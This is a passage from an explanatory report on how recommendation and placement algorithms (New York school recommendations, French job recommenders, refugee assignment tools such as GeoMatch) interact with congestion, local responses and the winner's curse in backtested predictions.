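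The full method raised the match rate to 76.2% for pupils with one option and to 95.8% for those with five or more. These rates leave out eligible pupils who received no recommendation, who numbered about 1,600 at 20% adoption and about 5,200 at 50%, nearly half of all those eligible. Caps spare many families a refusal, but they do not add seats. In the parts of the Bronx where no pupil had any option but Bronx Latin, the concave objective raised the number of matches from 9 to 25, out of 630 pupils.

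### The New York trial

In the autumn of 2025, the school system emailed recommendations to the parents of some pupils who had opened an application but not submitted it. It was deliberately cautious, including only 15 of the 56 programmes, none in the Bronx, and capping recommendations with the aim of a 95% admission rate even if 40% of recipients followed the advice.

The researchers randomly assigned each target middle school a treatment intensity of 0%, 50% or 100%, then drew the pupils to be treated within each school. This gave 444 treated pupils and 822 controls. To find out which programmes the controls would have been recommended, they reran the allocation with the two groups swapped.

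| Outcome | Treated | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Matched to a recommended programme | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |

The emails clearly changed some lists. The evidence that they changed where pupils ended up is weaker, because a difference that large would arise by chance about seven times in a hundred if the emails had no effect. By chance, 39% of control pupils lived in the Bronx, compared with 23% of treated pupils. The main analysis adjusts for the borough and size of each middle school. Without that adjustment, the p-value for matches is 0.104.

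Treated pupils may also have passed the advice on to others at their school. Untreated pupils in schools with 50% intensity were about eight percentage points more likely than pupils in schools with no treatment to rank the programmes they would have been recommended. If the advice spread this way, the simple comparison understates its effect. However, there were few untreated pupils in the schools with 50% intensity, and the gap could equally reflect differences between the schools.

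No recommended programme refused a treated pupil. Of the 73 treated pupils who ranked a recommended programme, 48 got into one higher on their list, and the other 25 all got into the recommended one. Among the 28 control pupils who ranked a recommended programme and did not get into one higher on their list, one was refused.

This record does not show that the caps work, because they hardly affected the trial. Treated pupils were eligible for an average of 1.65 programmes and received recommendations for 1.60, so the caps withheld only about 3% of the possible recommendations. The 25 applicants, spread over as many as 15 programmes, were also too few to create noticeable competition. The sample is small even for testing the 95% target, since there would still be a 7% chance of 25 admissions in a row if the true refusal rate were 10%.

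A test of congestion would need enough recommendations for the caps to matter, preferably with caps in some areas and none in others. A school district would be reluctant to leave some areas uncapped, since the simulations suggest that doing so would mislead families about their chances. The district could instead compare a strict cap with a looser one.

The trial provided a first measurement of adoption. The caps were based on the assumption that up to 40% of recipients would put a recommended programme at the top of their lists. Only 16.4% ranked one at all, fewer than a quarter of those put it first, and some would have ranked it without the recommendation. In a survey after the deadline, families most often said they ignored a recommendation because the programme's subject did not interest the child. Better-matched recommendations could therefore raise adoption, and the caps would then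 need to be lower.

### How far better recommendations can go

Chiang and colleagues estimated the most matches that recommendations could produce by recalculating the caps as if every recipient followed a recommendation. With the 15 programmes from the trial and a 95% target, the maximum was 873 matches for 4,982 eligible pupils, compared with the 42 that occurred that year. More than four in five eligible pupils would still go elsewhere, and any further increase would displace pupils who already had a "High" offer likelihood. Adding programmes to the scheme or adding seats would raise this maximum.

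Many of the extra matches take places from other applicants, since only half of the 56 programmes had any empty seats. The caps protect only applicants with a "High" offer likelihood. In the simulation at 20% adoption, the average programme's admission rate fell from 63.8% to 49.0% for applicants with a "Medium" likelihood and from 8.4% to 5.6% for those with a "Low" one. The "Medium" label remains correct at nearly every programme only because it covers every chance from 1% to 99%.

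Only 13% of the pupils who lost a seat at one of these programmes attended a target middle school, so the scheme moved seats towards the schools it was meant to help. It was less effective at moving seats from richer to poorer families. About 76% of the pupils who lost a seat qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, compared with 86% of those who gained one. Whether the exchange is worthwhile is a policy choice. The city chose to protect the pupils it had promised near-certain admission, and a different target could protect others.

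The caps also go out of date. When the researchers recalculated them on 2025–26 applications, four of the 15 fell to zero. Applications to those programmes seemed to have risen so much that the simulation missed the 95% target even before it added any recommendations. The trial had used caps based on the previous year, so it could recommend programmes that the updated caps would have excluded. The two sets of caps were closely correlated (0.945), but caps averaging 144 recommendations changed by an average of 48. Incomplete data for the later year explain some of the change. A wide safety margin would absorb many such errors but leave some seats empty.

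### Spreading vacancies over job seekers

New York's method requires a central match that researchers can rerun. Job search has no such match, so most work on congestion in job recommendation has tried to even out how often each vacancy is recommended. *Congestion-Avoiding Job Recommendation with Optimal Transport* (Bied, Perennes and colleagues, 2021) applies the mathematics of moving goods from many sources to many destinations at the lowest total cost, with *n* job seekers as the sources and *m* vacancies as the destinations.

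An ordinary recommender first scores how well each job seeker suits each vacancy. The method converts the scores into costs *C*ᵢⱼ, which are higher for worse matches. It then looks for a plan γᵢⱼ, the share of all recommendation weight that goes to the pair of job seeker *i* and vacancy *j*, in order to

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ(*C*ᵢⱼ + ε log γᵢⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = 1/*n* for every job seeker and Σᵢ γᵢⱼ = 1/*m* for every vacancy.

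The constraints give every job seeker the same total weight, and every vacancy the same total weight, so the plan cannot send everyone to a popular vacancy. A vacancy with several openings can get proportionally more weight. The ε term penalises plans that concentrate weight on a few pairs and makes the problem much faster to solve. Without that term, and with equal numbers of people and single-opening vacancies, this is the assignment problem used for refugees, with costs in place of predicted chances. The system shows each person the vacancies in order of their weight for that person in the plan.

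Bied and colleagues tested the method on French employment service records for logistics jobs, with 110,000 job seekers and 14,200 vacancies. Recall is the share of job seekers whose top ten recommendations included the job they took. The congestion score is −1 if a recommender shows every vacancy equally often and 0 if it shows only one vacancy.

| Method | Recall | Vacancies in at least one top ten | Congestion score |
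|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 31.4% | 25.2% | −0.64 |
| Optimal transport, ε = 1 | 22.0% | 31.8% | −0.75 |
| Optimal transport, ε = 0.1 | 15.3% | 41.2% | −0.81 |
| Random order | 0.2% | 100% | −0.99 |

Recall fell as congestion fell. It is hard to tell how much of that loss would matter to job seekers, because recall measures how well a system predicts what people did when nobody was redistributing recommendations. If a vacancy attracts a hundred applicants, recommending it to the one who got the job raises recall, but recommending it to the other 99 may waste their time.

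In the test, a larger ε spread recommendations less evenly, though in theory it should spread them more evenly. Job seekers see only the order of the vacancies, not their weights. A plan can divide each person's weight almost equally over thousands of vacancies and still rank the same one first for everyone.

Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues (2023), in *ReCon*, built the same idea into the training of the recommender. Their model minimises

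*O*ₘ + λ*O*꜀,

where *O*ₘ is the recommender's usual loss and *O*꜀ is the cost of the transport plan, adjusted to penalise high scores for pairs outside the plan. A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding congestion. On past applications from the Flemish employment service and the job site CareerBuilder, some values of λ reduced congestion with little or no loss of accuracy. Training takes longer, but the developers can update the model as new applications arrive without a separate redistribution step. A later method, *JoLA* (2025), instead trains on an estimate of each vacancy's share of recommendations, and it also aims to give exposure to vacancies that would otherwise reach nobody.

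All these tests used past records, so no job seeker saw the redistributed lists. Spreading recommendations evenly can also still leave many people competing for each vacancy. If each of the 110,000 logistics workers sees ten vacancies, an even spread shows each vacancy to about 77 people, and the competition depends on how many of them apply.

The French team has since run field experiments, reported in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026), comparing rankings that combine how much a job seeker would like a vacancy with the chance of being hired. In their model, that chance depends on the person and the vacancy but not on how many others apply. They designed the experiments to compare algorithms, not to measure the effects of a large rollout.

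### A congestion-aware experiment with employers

Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) tested a congestion-aware recommender system on real job seekers in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*. They worked with La Bonne Boîte, a French employment service website that predicts which employers are about to hire and encourages people to apply even without an advertised vacancy. In November and December 2019, the service emailed 533,557 job seekers recommendations drawn from about 39,000 employers, and another 266,740 served as the control group.

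The recommendations came from a model that maximises the expected number of hires in each local area:

Σᵢ Σⱼ P(recommend *j* to *i*) × P(*i* applies) × P(*j* considers the application) × P(*j* hires *i*).

In the model, job seekers are less likely to apply to an employer, and less likely to be hired, the further the employer's occupation is from the one they are looking for. An employer is also less likely to consider an application as applications rise relative to its predicted hires, which keeps the model from sending everyone to the employers with the best prospects. The service drew each recommendation at random using the model's probabilities, so the researchers could compare pairs of job seekers and employers that were equally likely to be recommended.

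Over the next four months, the emails had no detectable effect on the overall share of people who found work. The share who found a short-term job rose by 0.14 percentage points from about 15%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Recommending a particular employer raised the chance of being hired there by 18%, but that chance was only about 0.04% to begin with.

The effect was small mainly because few people changed where they applied. Job seekers applied to 7.3% of the recommended employers, and would have applied to an estimated 6.2% anyway. About one in 143 applications to recommended employers led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 if the applications had gone to employers on the site in general. Better targeting could therefore have a larger effect if a service can persuade more people to follow its recommendations.

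To test for congestion, Behaghel and colleagues randomly chose some employers to receive about twice as many recommendations as others, an average of 85 instead of 41. Applications to the heavily recommended employers succeeded 0.663% of the time, compared with 0.765% for the others (p = 0.09). The researchers interpret this as a sign of congestion, but crowding alone doesn't convincingly explain such a large gap. They estimate that the extra recommendations increased applications per employer by only about 4%. Even if the employers had hired nobody extra, this would have lowered the success rate by about 4%, but the measured fall was 13%. Much of the gap is probably due to chance or to sending less suitable people to the heavily recommended employers.

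The experiment also could not measure harm to job seekers who got no emails. The researchers tried to do so by comparing whole areas, as in the earlier French counselling trial, but the effects were too small to detect. As in New York, adoption was too low to cause congestion, so the system's safeguards were largely untested.

### What each method must know about adoption

The methods need different information about how people will respond, and none of the teams had good data on it beforehand.

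| Method | What it must know about adoption | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Caps from a simulated match | The share of people who follow a recommendation, and where they put it on their lists | Refusals if the guess is too low, unused seats if it is too high |
| Optimal transport | No rate, but even exposure works best if people respond similarly to every vacancy | Crowding at the vacancies people like most |
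| Maximising expected hires | How the chance of applying differs between employers | Too many recommendations to the employers people prefer |

New York's method has the most demanding requirement because it makes the strongest claim. A prediction that 95% of applicants will get in depends on how many people apply, so the system needs an actual adoption rate. Optimal transport can work without one because it makes no such prediction. But without an adoption rate, a system can only compare vacancies with one another and can't detect when it has made too many recommendations overall.

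The French hiring model falls between the two. It assumes that everyone applies when the service recommends an employer in their own occupation, but only about 8% did. This error probably did less damage than it would have in New York, because the model compares crowding at each employer with a local average inflated by the same error. An error that differed between employers would matter more. For example, if job seekers strongly preferred well-known firms, the model would send too many people to them.

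Adoption may need to be measured more than once. The New York figures come from emails to parents, and recommendations inside the application website might attract far more attention. Families may also follow the advice more often once they see that earlier recommendations led to places, so caps that work well one year may be too high the next.

A service can instead track applications as they arrive. Mashayekhi and colleagues describe a system proposed for LinkedIn that forecasts how many applications each vacancy will get, then moves the vacancy down people's recommendations if it expects too many and up if it expects too few. This suits a job site where people apply every day, but it would have helped little in New York's trial, where only 10 of the 444 treated pupils had saved any programme to their lists a day before the emails went out.

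## How places respond to the people sent to them

Caps stop a recommender from sending too many people to the same slots, but they don't account for how newcomers change a place. Newcomers become contacts for later arrivals, take up caseworkers' time, give schools a reason to improve and alter the neighbourhoods they move into. Some of these effects make outcomes worse than the system predicted, and others make them better.

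### Compatriots as rivals and as contacts

The forty Swahili-speaking mechanics in the earlier example could compete for the same jobs or pass each other job leads. Beaman (2012), in *Social Networks and the Dynamics of Labour Market Outcomes*, found that compatriots do both. Refugees in the United States did worse in the job market when many others from their country had reached the same city in the same year or the year before, and better when more of their compatriots had been there longer.

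The data cover refugees whom the International Rescue Committee resettled between 2001 and 2005. The agency chose the city for anyone without family in the country, using only characteristics in its records. These refugees therefore could not distort the comparison by choosing cities where their compatriots were thriving.

The 2008 draft *Social Networks and the Dynamics of Labor Market Outcomes* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of compatriots who had arrived a year earlier lowered a newcomer's chance of having a job by 4.8 percentage points. A similar increase in the number who had been in the country for two years raised that chance by 4.6 points. *Social networks and the dynamics of labour market outcomes*, a Journalist's Resource summary of the published version, gives matching figures and a sample size of about 1,700 men.

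Beaman explains the pattern with a model of job tips. In each period, everyone in a network hears about a job directly with probability *a*. Unemployed people take the job, while employed people pass the tip to a randomly chosen unemployed member. If *E* members have jobs and *U* are looking, a newcomer's chance of finding work is

*a* + *aE*/*U*.

A large group of arrivals increases *U* immediately, but it increases *E* only once its members find work.

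In Beaman's example, *a* is 0.35, workers have a 20% chance of losing their job each period, and each person stays in the market for four periods. Normally, about 68% of newcomers find work in their first period. If one group of arrivals is twice the usual size, its rate falls to 57%. The next group's rate is 64%, and the two groups after that reach 70% and 75%.

In the model, a larger group does not reduce anyone's chance of hearing about a job directly, so members compete only for tips. This assumption is reasonable for the groups in the data, which averaged fewer than 30 people a year in medium-sized cities. Forty mechanics in a town with a few garages would also compete for the jobs themselves, so their first year would probably be worse than the model predicts.

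Swiss evidence suggests that refugees benefit when compatriots already live nearby. Martén, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Ethnic networks can foster the economic integration of refugees*, studied people with temporary protection who arrived between 2008 and 2013. Officials assigned them to cantons without meeting them, and the law kept them there for at least five years. A 10% increase in the number of people of the same nationality in the canton raised employment in the third year by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average rate. If the relationship holds for larger changes, doubling the number would add about two points.

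Martén and colleagues also found signs of how the networks operate. On average, 36% of a refugee's past and present co-workers shared the refugee's nationality. The figure would have been about 23% if people had been randomly distributed among firms in the same canton and sector. The number of immigrants from other countries had no detectable effect on refugees' employment.

These results are compatible with the losses that Beaman found, because the Swiss study counts all compatriots already in the canton, however long they have been there, and most were not competing newcomers. The study shows the average effect of a larger community, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if officials suddenly sent many more people to a community.

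*The impact of co-national networks on asylum seekers' employment* (Stips and Kis-Katos, 2020) compared male asylum seekers of different nationalities in the same German county and year. More employed compatriots raised a man's chance of having a job and more compatriots without work lowered it, but the size of the network did not matter. Beaman's formula predicts both effects, since employed compatriots add to *E* and those without work add to *U*.

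Stips and Kis-Katos found no strong evidence that the timing of compatriots' arrival mattered. Their data exclude recognised refugees, who would often be the most useful contacts. Only about 3% of the male asylum seekers had jobs, so few could pass on job tips.

The type of contact can matter too. In *Ethnic Enclaves, Self-employment, and the Economic Performance of Refugees*, Andersson (2020) found that refugees in Sweden were more likely to start a business if a larger share of their local compatriots were self-employed. A larger share of compatriots in the local population did not make this more likely, and in some cases made it less likely.

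A placement tool would therefore need data on how many compatriots in each place have work and how long they have been there. The Swiss version of GeoMatch includes nationality, so its predictions reflect the average benefit of past networks in each canton. But it cannot separate that benefit from other reasons why a nationality does well in a canton, or predict how the benefit would change if the tool sent more people there.

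### Caseworkers with a backlog

Newly arrived refugees in the United States need help with school enrolment, English classes and finding work, and each local affiliate has only a few caseworkers to provide it. An affiliate can stay within its annual quota and still fall behind if too many families arrive at once. Suppose an affiliate can take on one new family a week. If four families arrive in the first week, three have to wait, the last of them until the fourth week, whereas none would have to wait if they arrived a week apart.

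Bansak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement*, add this queue to the assignment problem. Write *b*ₜ for the number of cases waiting at an affiliate at the end of period *t*, *z*ₜ for new placements and *s*ₜ for cases that staff begin to serve. Then

*b*ₜ = max(0, *b*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *s*ₜ).

The agency wants to maximise

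predicted jobs − α × (cases over quota) − γ × (average backlog),

where α and γ express how much it wants to avoid each problem. The algorithm places each case as it arrives. It starts from the predicted chance of employment at each affiliate, subtracts a penalty for using up the quota and another for the current backlog, and chooses the affiliate with the highest score. The quota penalty rises when an affiliate receives a case and falls when it doesn't, which also spreads arrivals over time.

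The researchers tested the method on 3,819 cases that a US agency placed in 2015. About 70% had ties to a particular area and had to go to the affiliate there. The table compares the method with the agency's actual placements, with a method that uses the previous year's arrivals to forecast who will come, and with a version that ignores backlogs.

| Method | Predicted employment | Cases over quota | Average backlog |
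|---|---|---|---|
| Actual placements | 37.3% | 0 | 227 |
| Forecast from last year's arrivals | 45.0% | 108 | 180 |
| Learning during the year | 44.6% | 71 | 151 |
| Learning, ignoring backlogs | 44.4% | 123 | 203 |

With α at 3 and γ at 5, the learning method scores 48% higher than the forecasting method on the combined objective. Under these weights, reducing the average number of cases waiting over the year by one is worth five jobs. An agency that cared only about predicted employment would prefer the forecasting method, which yields about 15 more predicted jobs.

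Overload probably does more harm than the employment column shows. Bansak and colleagues say that bursts of arrivals can overburden staff and make it hard to provide the required services on time. They also note that some Swiss localities have temporarily suspended placements because their reception facilities were full. But in their model, a family that waits months for a caseworker has the same predicted chance of employment as one that gets help immediately.

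If delays reduce employment, the ranking of the methods could easily change. The forecasting method's advantage is only 0.4 percentage points, so a small drop in employment from its longer backlog would cancel it. To check this, an agency would need data linking waiting times to later employment. The backlog figures are also approximate because they assume each affiliate serves cases at a steady rate in proportion to its quota. They measure how unevenly cases arrive, which the agency tracks, but not how many hours of work each case requires.

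### Schools that compete for better-informed families

More demand for good schools can fill their seats, but it can also push schools to improve. *Approximating the Equilibrium Effects of Informed School Choice* (Allende, Gallego and Neilson, 2019; last revised March 2026) estimates both effects from the Chilean trial described earlier, in which families received a short video and a school report card.

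In 2010, the researchers visited 133 public preschools that served low-income families and surveyed 1,832 parents. Parents at randomly chosen preschools received the information, including a comparison of nearby schools' test scores, prices and locations. Among families who had not yet enrolled their child, those who received the information chose schools with about 0.10 standard deviations higher value added, an estimate of how much a school contributes to its pupils' test scores. Their children scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests in fourth grade and, if they took it, on the university entrance exam years later.

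The information may also have helped children without moving them to better schools. Families who had already enrolled their child did not switch to better schools, but those children also scored 0.24 to 0.29 standard deviations higher on the entrance exam. Allende and colleagues suggest that the video may have made parents pay more attention to education generally. Their model of a national rollout includes only changes in the quality of the schools that children attend.

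The model covers 53 urban markets and adds one part of the response at a time:

1. Families choose schools by quality, price, distance and other features. The researchers use the trial to estimate how much more weight families give to quality after receiving the information, then apply that change to nearly all families. Schools stay as they are and can admit everyone who applies.
2. Schools have limited seats, which deferred acceptance allocates with a lottery.
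3. Private schools adjust their quality in response to the new demand, families choose again, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

The table shows the change in average school quality, in standard deviations, compared with no information. The last row repeats the third step with a 10% higher cost of providing quality.

| What the model includes | Low-income families | All families |
|---|---|---|
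| New choices only | +0.19 | +0.12 |
| Limited seats | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Limited seats and school response | +0.23 | +0.17 |
| The same, with costs 10% higher | +0.15 | +0.06 |

Limited seats remove about 40% of the gain for low-income families and half of the gain overall. Schools' response more than makes up for both losses, unless costs rise. If costs are 10% higher, the average gain for all families is no larger than if schools had not responded.

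The result depends on how the model explains schools' choices. Suppose a school attracts a share *s* of pupils, receives *R* per pupil after other costs, and spends *c* per pupil for each unit of quality *q*. Its surplus is proportional to *s*(*R* − *cq*). Raising quality attracts more pupils but reduces the surplus on each one, and the two effects balance when

*q* = *R*/*c* − *s*/*s*′,

where *s*′ is how quickly the school's share rises with quality. The first term is the quality at which the surplus would be zero. The second is how far below that level the school can stay without losing too many pupils.

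Report cards make families respond more strongly to differences in quality, which increases *s*′. In the model, this cuts the median value of the second term from 0.65 to 0.42 before any school adjusts. If *R*/*c* is 1.5, quality rises from 0.85 to 1.08. A 10% rise in *c* lowers *R*/*c* to about 1.36 and quality to 0.94, cancelling more than half of the improvement. Costs might well rise if many schools tried to hire better teachers at once.

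The researchers have not observed how schools respond to the report cards. They infer each school's costs by assuming that it already chooses its quality according to the model, then use the same model to predict how it would respond. Schools that pursue other aims, or that struggle to improve even when they want to, could respond much less than predicted.

A full school has little reason to compete for more pupils. In Chile, it may still gain by attracting poorer pupils, who bring a larger government subsidy and have priority in admissions. The model includes this incentive, which many other school systems lack. It also assumes that fees and public schools stay the same and that no school opens, closes or expands. Public schools might improve too, so holding them fixed probably makes the estimate more conservative.

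There is some direct evidence that schools respond to better information. Allende and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Andrabi, Das and Khwaja, in which report cards distributed across whole villages in Pakistan raised achievement and led schools to change. The effect in large cities is less clear, because parents there can choose among many more schools. Results so far from the Chilean market-level experiment described earlier cover children's placements, not changes in the schools.

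To test the prediction, Allende and colleagues propose dividing Santiago into hexagons and, in half of them, offering information to a quarter of families. Schools near a boundary would draw pupils from both sides, so the analysis would use only schools near the centre of each hexagon. At that coverage, the model predicts that quality would improve by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Simulations suggest that hexagons with a radius of four kilometres would give a 97% chance of detecting this improvement.

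### Neighbourhoods that change as people move in

In the 1990s, a US experiment called Moving to Opportunity offered poor families housing vouchers to help them move to lower-poverty neighbourhoods, and children who moved when young later earned more. But a programme that moves many families also changes who lives in each neighbourhood.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, East and West, have 100 children each, and 80 are poor in East and 20 in West. Every child's future income, on some scale, is 100 minus half the percentage of poor children in the neighbourhood, so children can expect 60 in East and 90 in West. Moving one poor child from East to West in a trial would raise that child's expected income by about 30.

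If ten poor children instead swap places with ten richer ones, East's figure rises to 65 and West's falls to 85. The ten poor children gain 25 each, and the ten richer children lose 25 each. Those who stay in East gain 5 each, and those who stay in West lose 5. The average across all 200 children remains 75.

A large programme can raise the average only if neighbourhoods affect some children more than others, or if the effect of poverty is not linear. Mixing poor and richer children raises the average if the poor children gain more from a better neighbourhood than the richer ones lose from a worse one, and lowers it if they gain less.

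Chyn and Daruich (2025), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Effects of Neighborhood-Based Interventions on Children*, model the US economy with housing costs and neighbourhood effects that change as people move. Successive generations of families choose where to live, and children's skills depend partly on their neighbourhood. In the model, large-scale housing vouchers reduce inequality and improve children's skills enough to outweigh higher taxes and the other wider effects.

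In the model in Chyn and Daruich's 2022 working paper, vouchers also produce larger long-run gains than subsidies for particular neighbourhoods do, though the subsidies might still attract more political support during the transition. The model's predictions match evidence from housing programmes, so it is more credible for moves on that scale. Its predictions for moving far more people depend on its assumptions about how families and neighbourhoods would adjust.

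*Neighborhood effects and housing vouchers* (2021) uses a different model to study which voucher rules would most increase children's later earnings. Its simulated vouchers are valid only in areas with relatively high scores in the Opportunity Atlas, a database of how children from each US neighbourhood fare as adults. These scores describe neighbourhoods before the programme, so they could become outdated if enough families moved because of them.

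### Assigning people who compete for the same jobs

An agency could account for such responses when it assigns people. In *Migration as Submodular Optimization*, Gölz and Procaccia (2018) do this for competition between people with similar skills. Their example is the immigration from the former Soviet Union to Israel in 1990 and 1991, which included so many doctors and engineers that they saturated the local job markets.

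Their method requires diminishing returns. Let *f*(*S*) be the expected number of people in work under a set *S* of placements, each pairing one person with one place. If *T* contains all the placements in *S* and perhaps others, then adding a new placement *x* must satisfy

*f*(*S* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*T*).

Having other people already in a place never increases how much an extra person adds to total employment. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular.

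Suppose a town has one engineering job, and each engineer sent there has a 60% chance of qualifying for it. Sending one engineer fills 0.6 jobs on average. Sending two raises the average only to 0.84, because both might qualify for the same job. A system that adds up separate predictions would predict 1.2. If another town offers each engineer a 50% chance, the system would send both to the first town, even though sending one to each would fill 1.1 jobs on average.

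Gölz and Procaccia show that three models of job search have diminishing returns:

- People first qualify for work, and the number of jobs in their profession limits how many are hired.
- People apply in random order to the jobs that remain, until they get one or run out of vacancies.
- A coordinator matches people to suitable jobs so as to fill as many as possible.

Finding the best assignment under these models can take too long, so the researchers use a greedy algorithm. At each step, it adds the placement that most increases expected employment, given those already made. If the model is accurate, the algorithm guarantees at least about a third of the highest possible expected employment, and in practice such algorithms usually do much better.

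In simulations, the greedy algorithm often increased employment by 10% or more compared with a method that ignores competition. The simulations typically involved 100 migrants in two professions and 100 jobs spread over several places. The algorithm was given an exact model of how the migrants competed, so the results show how much accounting for competition could help, but not how strong competition is in practice. Measuring that would require data on refugees' occupations, which at least one major US resettlement agency did not record at the time.

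Networks of settled arrivals can violate the condition of diminishing returns. If the first few people find jobs and later help others find work, the tenth person may add more to total employment than the first. An algorithm that accounts only for competition among arrivals would keep spreading a group out, even where placing its members together over several years would work better.

### A simulation of refugee placement in Germany

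*Unintended Impacts of Automation for Integration* (Kappenberger, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) simulates a placement tool that changes the communities it sends people to. Germany currently distributes asylum seekers among its 16 states according to each state's population and tax revenue, with little regard for where an individual would do best. The paper compares this system with an algorithm similar to GeoMatch, using simulated arrivals from 2016 to 2021.

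Two models were fitted to survey data on 6,312 refugees. One predicts whether a person has a job or is in professional training, and the other predicts whether the person has frequent contact with people outside their own group. Their inputs include personal characteristics and conditions in each state, such as unemployment and attitudes to immigrants. Each round of placements changes the make-up of local communities, which affects the prospects of later arrivals.

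The algorithm improved employment and social contact overall, but the gains varied by region and group and could increase existing inequalities. Kappenberger and colleagues conclude that assessments of such tools must include their effects on local communities.

The simulation depends on several strong assumptions. It uses the same predictive models to choose placements and to determine how people fare, so it never tests the algorithm against outcomes that the models would not predict. The employment model was also poor at identifying which refugees in the survey had work. If it is wrong about who benefits from a particular state, the simulation will still show those refugees benefiting there.

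The simulation's community effects are based on associations in the survey, which may partly reflect other differences between states. The researchers also grouped nationalities into 22 world regions because many countries had too few respondents. This means Syrians and Iraqis count as one community, even though they may not share job leads. The simulation is useful for exploring how a tool's effects could build up over several years, but it is weak evidence of how large those effects would be in Germany.

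### When a response amplifies or cancels a prediction

A response cancels part of a prediction if the place gets worse as people arrive, and amplifies it if the place improves.

Suppose one city initially offers newcomers a chance of finding work *d* percentage points higher than another city does. Each point of advantage draws *k* more people, and each extra person changes the advantage by *r* points. Once the predictions match the outcomes, the advantage *D* satisfies *D* = *d* + *krD*, so

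*D* = *d*/(1 − *kr*).

If the initial advantage is ten points, *k* is 10 and each extra person lowers the advantage by 0.05 points, then *kr* is −0.5 and the final advantage is about 6.7 points. If each extra person raises it by 0.05 points instead, the final advantage is 20 points. If *kr* is 1 or more, the advantage keeps growing until something else stops it, such as a shortage of housing or a legal quota.

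*r* can change over time. In Beaman's model, a large group of arrivals reduces the chances of those who come in the next period but improves those of people who come later. School places can fill within one admissions round, while improving teaching may take years. Caseworkers are overloaded when many families arrive at once, but US resettlement agencies receive funding in proportion to their approved capacity, so steady growth could pay for more staff.

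An agency can influence how a city responds by timing its placements. If it sends forty mechanics in one year, they all look for work before any of them can help the others. If it sends ten a year for four years, later groups can get help from earlier arrivals who already have jobs, so the predictions are more likely to hold.

Amplification can also make a mistaken prediction come true. Suppose two cities are equally good for a small national group, but the first few members to arrive in one of them happen to do well. A model fitted to their records ranks that city higher, so more of the group is sent there. After a few difficult years, the early arrivals have jobs and can help newcomers, so the city is now the better choice. The records support the original prediction, although the other city would have done just as well if the model had ranked it first.

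## Refugee placement: predicted gains and the gains measured in a trial

Until 2026, every published estimate of how much outcome-based placement helps refugees came from a backtest, which uses past records to estimate what a system would have achieved if it had been used. A randomised trial in Switzerland has now measured the effect directly. Placement by algorithm raised employment, but by less than half as many percentage points as the first Swiss backtest had predicted.

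### The 2018 backtest

*Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) tested the method behind GeoMatch on American and Swiss records. Each place had its own model, as in the later Swiss tool, but the researchers scored a family by the chance that at least one member would find work instead of averaging the adults' predictions. For a couple whose individual chances are 30% and 40%, this is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% if the two outcomes are independent. The algorithm then chose the assignment with the highest average score, while giving each place as many cases as it had actually received.

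The Swiss data covered 22,159 people of working age who arrived between 1999 and 2013 and received subsidiary protection, a status for people who need protection but do not qualify as refugees. The researchers fitted the models to arrivals up to 2012, then reassigned 888 people who had arrived in 2013 and could have gone to any canton. Under their actual placements, 15% had work at the end of their third calendar year. The models predicted 26% under the new placements, a relative increase of 73%. In a similar test on 919 refugees in the United States, predicted employment after 90 days was 48% under the new placements, compared with 34% under the actual ones.

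The 15% was observed, but the 26% is an average of predictions from the same models that chose the placements. Nobody knows how the 888 people would have fared in those placements. The researchers acknowledged they had not tested the method on new arrivals and said a randomised trial would be the ideal test.

### Why the highest prediction tends to be too high

Suppose a refugee has a 20% chance of finding work in each of three cantons. The records are limited, so each canton's estimate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, independently of the others. The estimates are right on average, but an algorithm that picks the canton with the highest estimate will pick one at 30% whenever there is one, which happens seven times in eight. The average estimate for the chosen canton is therefore 27.5%. The predicted gain is 7.5 percentage points, although the refugee's actual chance of finding work is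 still 20%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Limited slots reduce it but don't remove it. If two such refugees must fill one slot in each of two cantons, there are only two possible assignments, and the one with the higher predictions has an average prediction of 23.75%. Choosing among 26 cantons for hundreds of people gives far more opportunities to select predictions that are too high by chance.

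Checking the model's accuracy on other past refugees would not reveal the problem. Nobody chose those refugees' cantons for their high predictions, so the errors cancel out. A better check is to fit a second model to different records and use it to judge the first model's choices. In the three-canton example, the second model's errors are unrelated to the choice, so its predictions average 20%, which is correct.

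Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this remedy fails if both models make the same mistake. In a simplified version of one of their mathematical examples, good English raises a refugee's chance of work 10 percentage points above the average in every location, and poor English lowers it by 10 points. Nearly all past refugees went to a city and very few to a village, so the records give little evidence of whether English helps everywhere or only in the city. Many models use a penalty on large effects, called regularisation, to avoid fitting noise. Here the penalty makes the model split the effect between the two explanations, so it predicts that English matters only half as much in the village as in the city.

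| | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Good English, predicted | +10 | +5 |
| Poor English, predicted | −10 | −5 |
| Good English, true | +10 | +10 |
| Poor English, true | −10 | −10 |

The model now recommends that a good English speaker in the village swap places with a poor English speaker in the city. It predicts that the swap will raise their combined chances by 10 points, but the swap actually leaves them unchanged. A second model with the same penalty, fitted to fresh records, makes the same mistake, so it appears to confirm the gain. Both models also predict past outcomes well, because almost nobody in the records lived in the village.

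### False gains in a simulated resettlement programme

Bastani and colleagues then built a simulation that resembles the American data from 2018, with 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees and 1,000 new ones. Each simulated refugee's chance of work is the average of a personal score and a location score, so moving from one location to another changes everyone's chance by the same amount. As long as the number of people sent to each location stays the same, no assignment can change expected employment.

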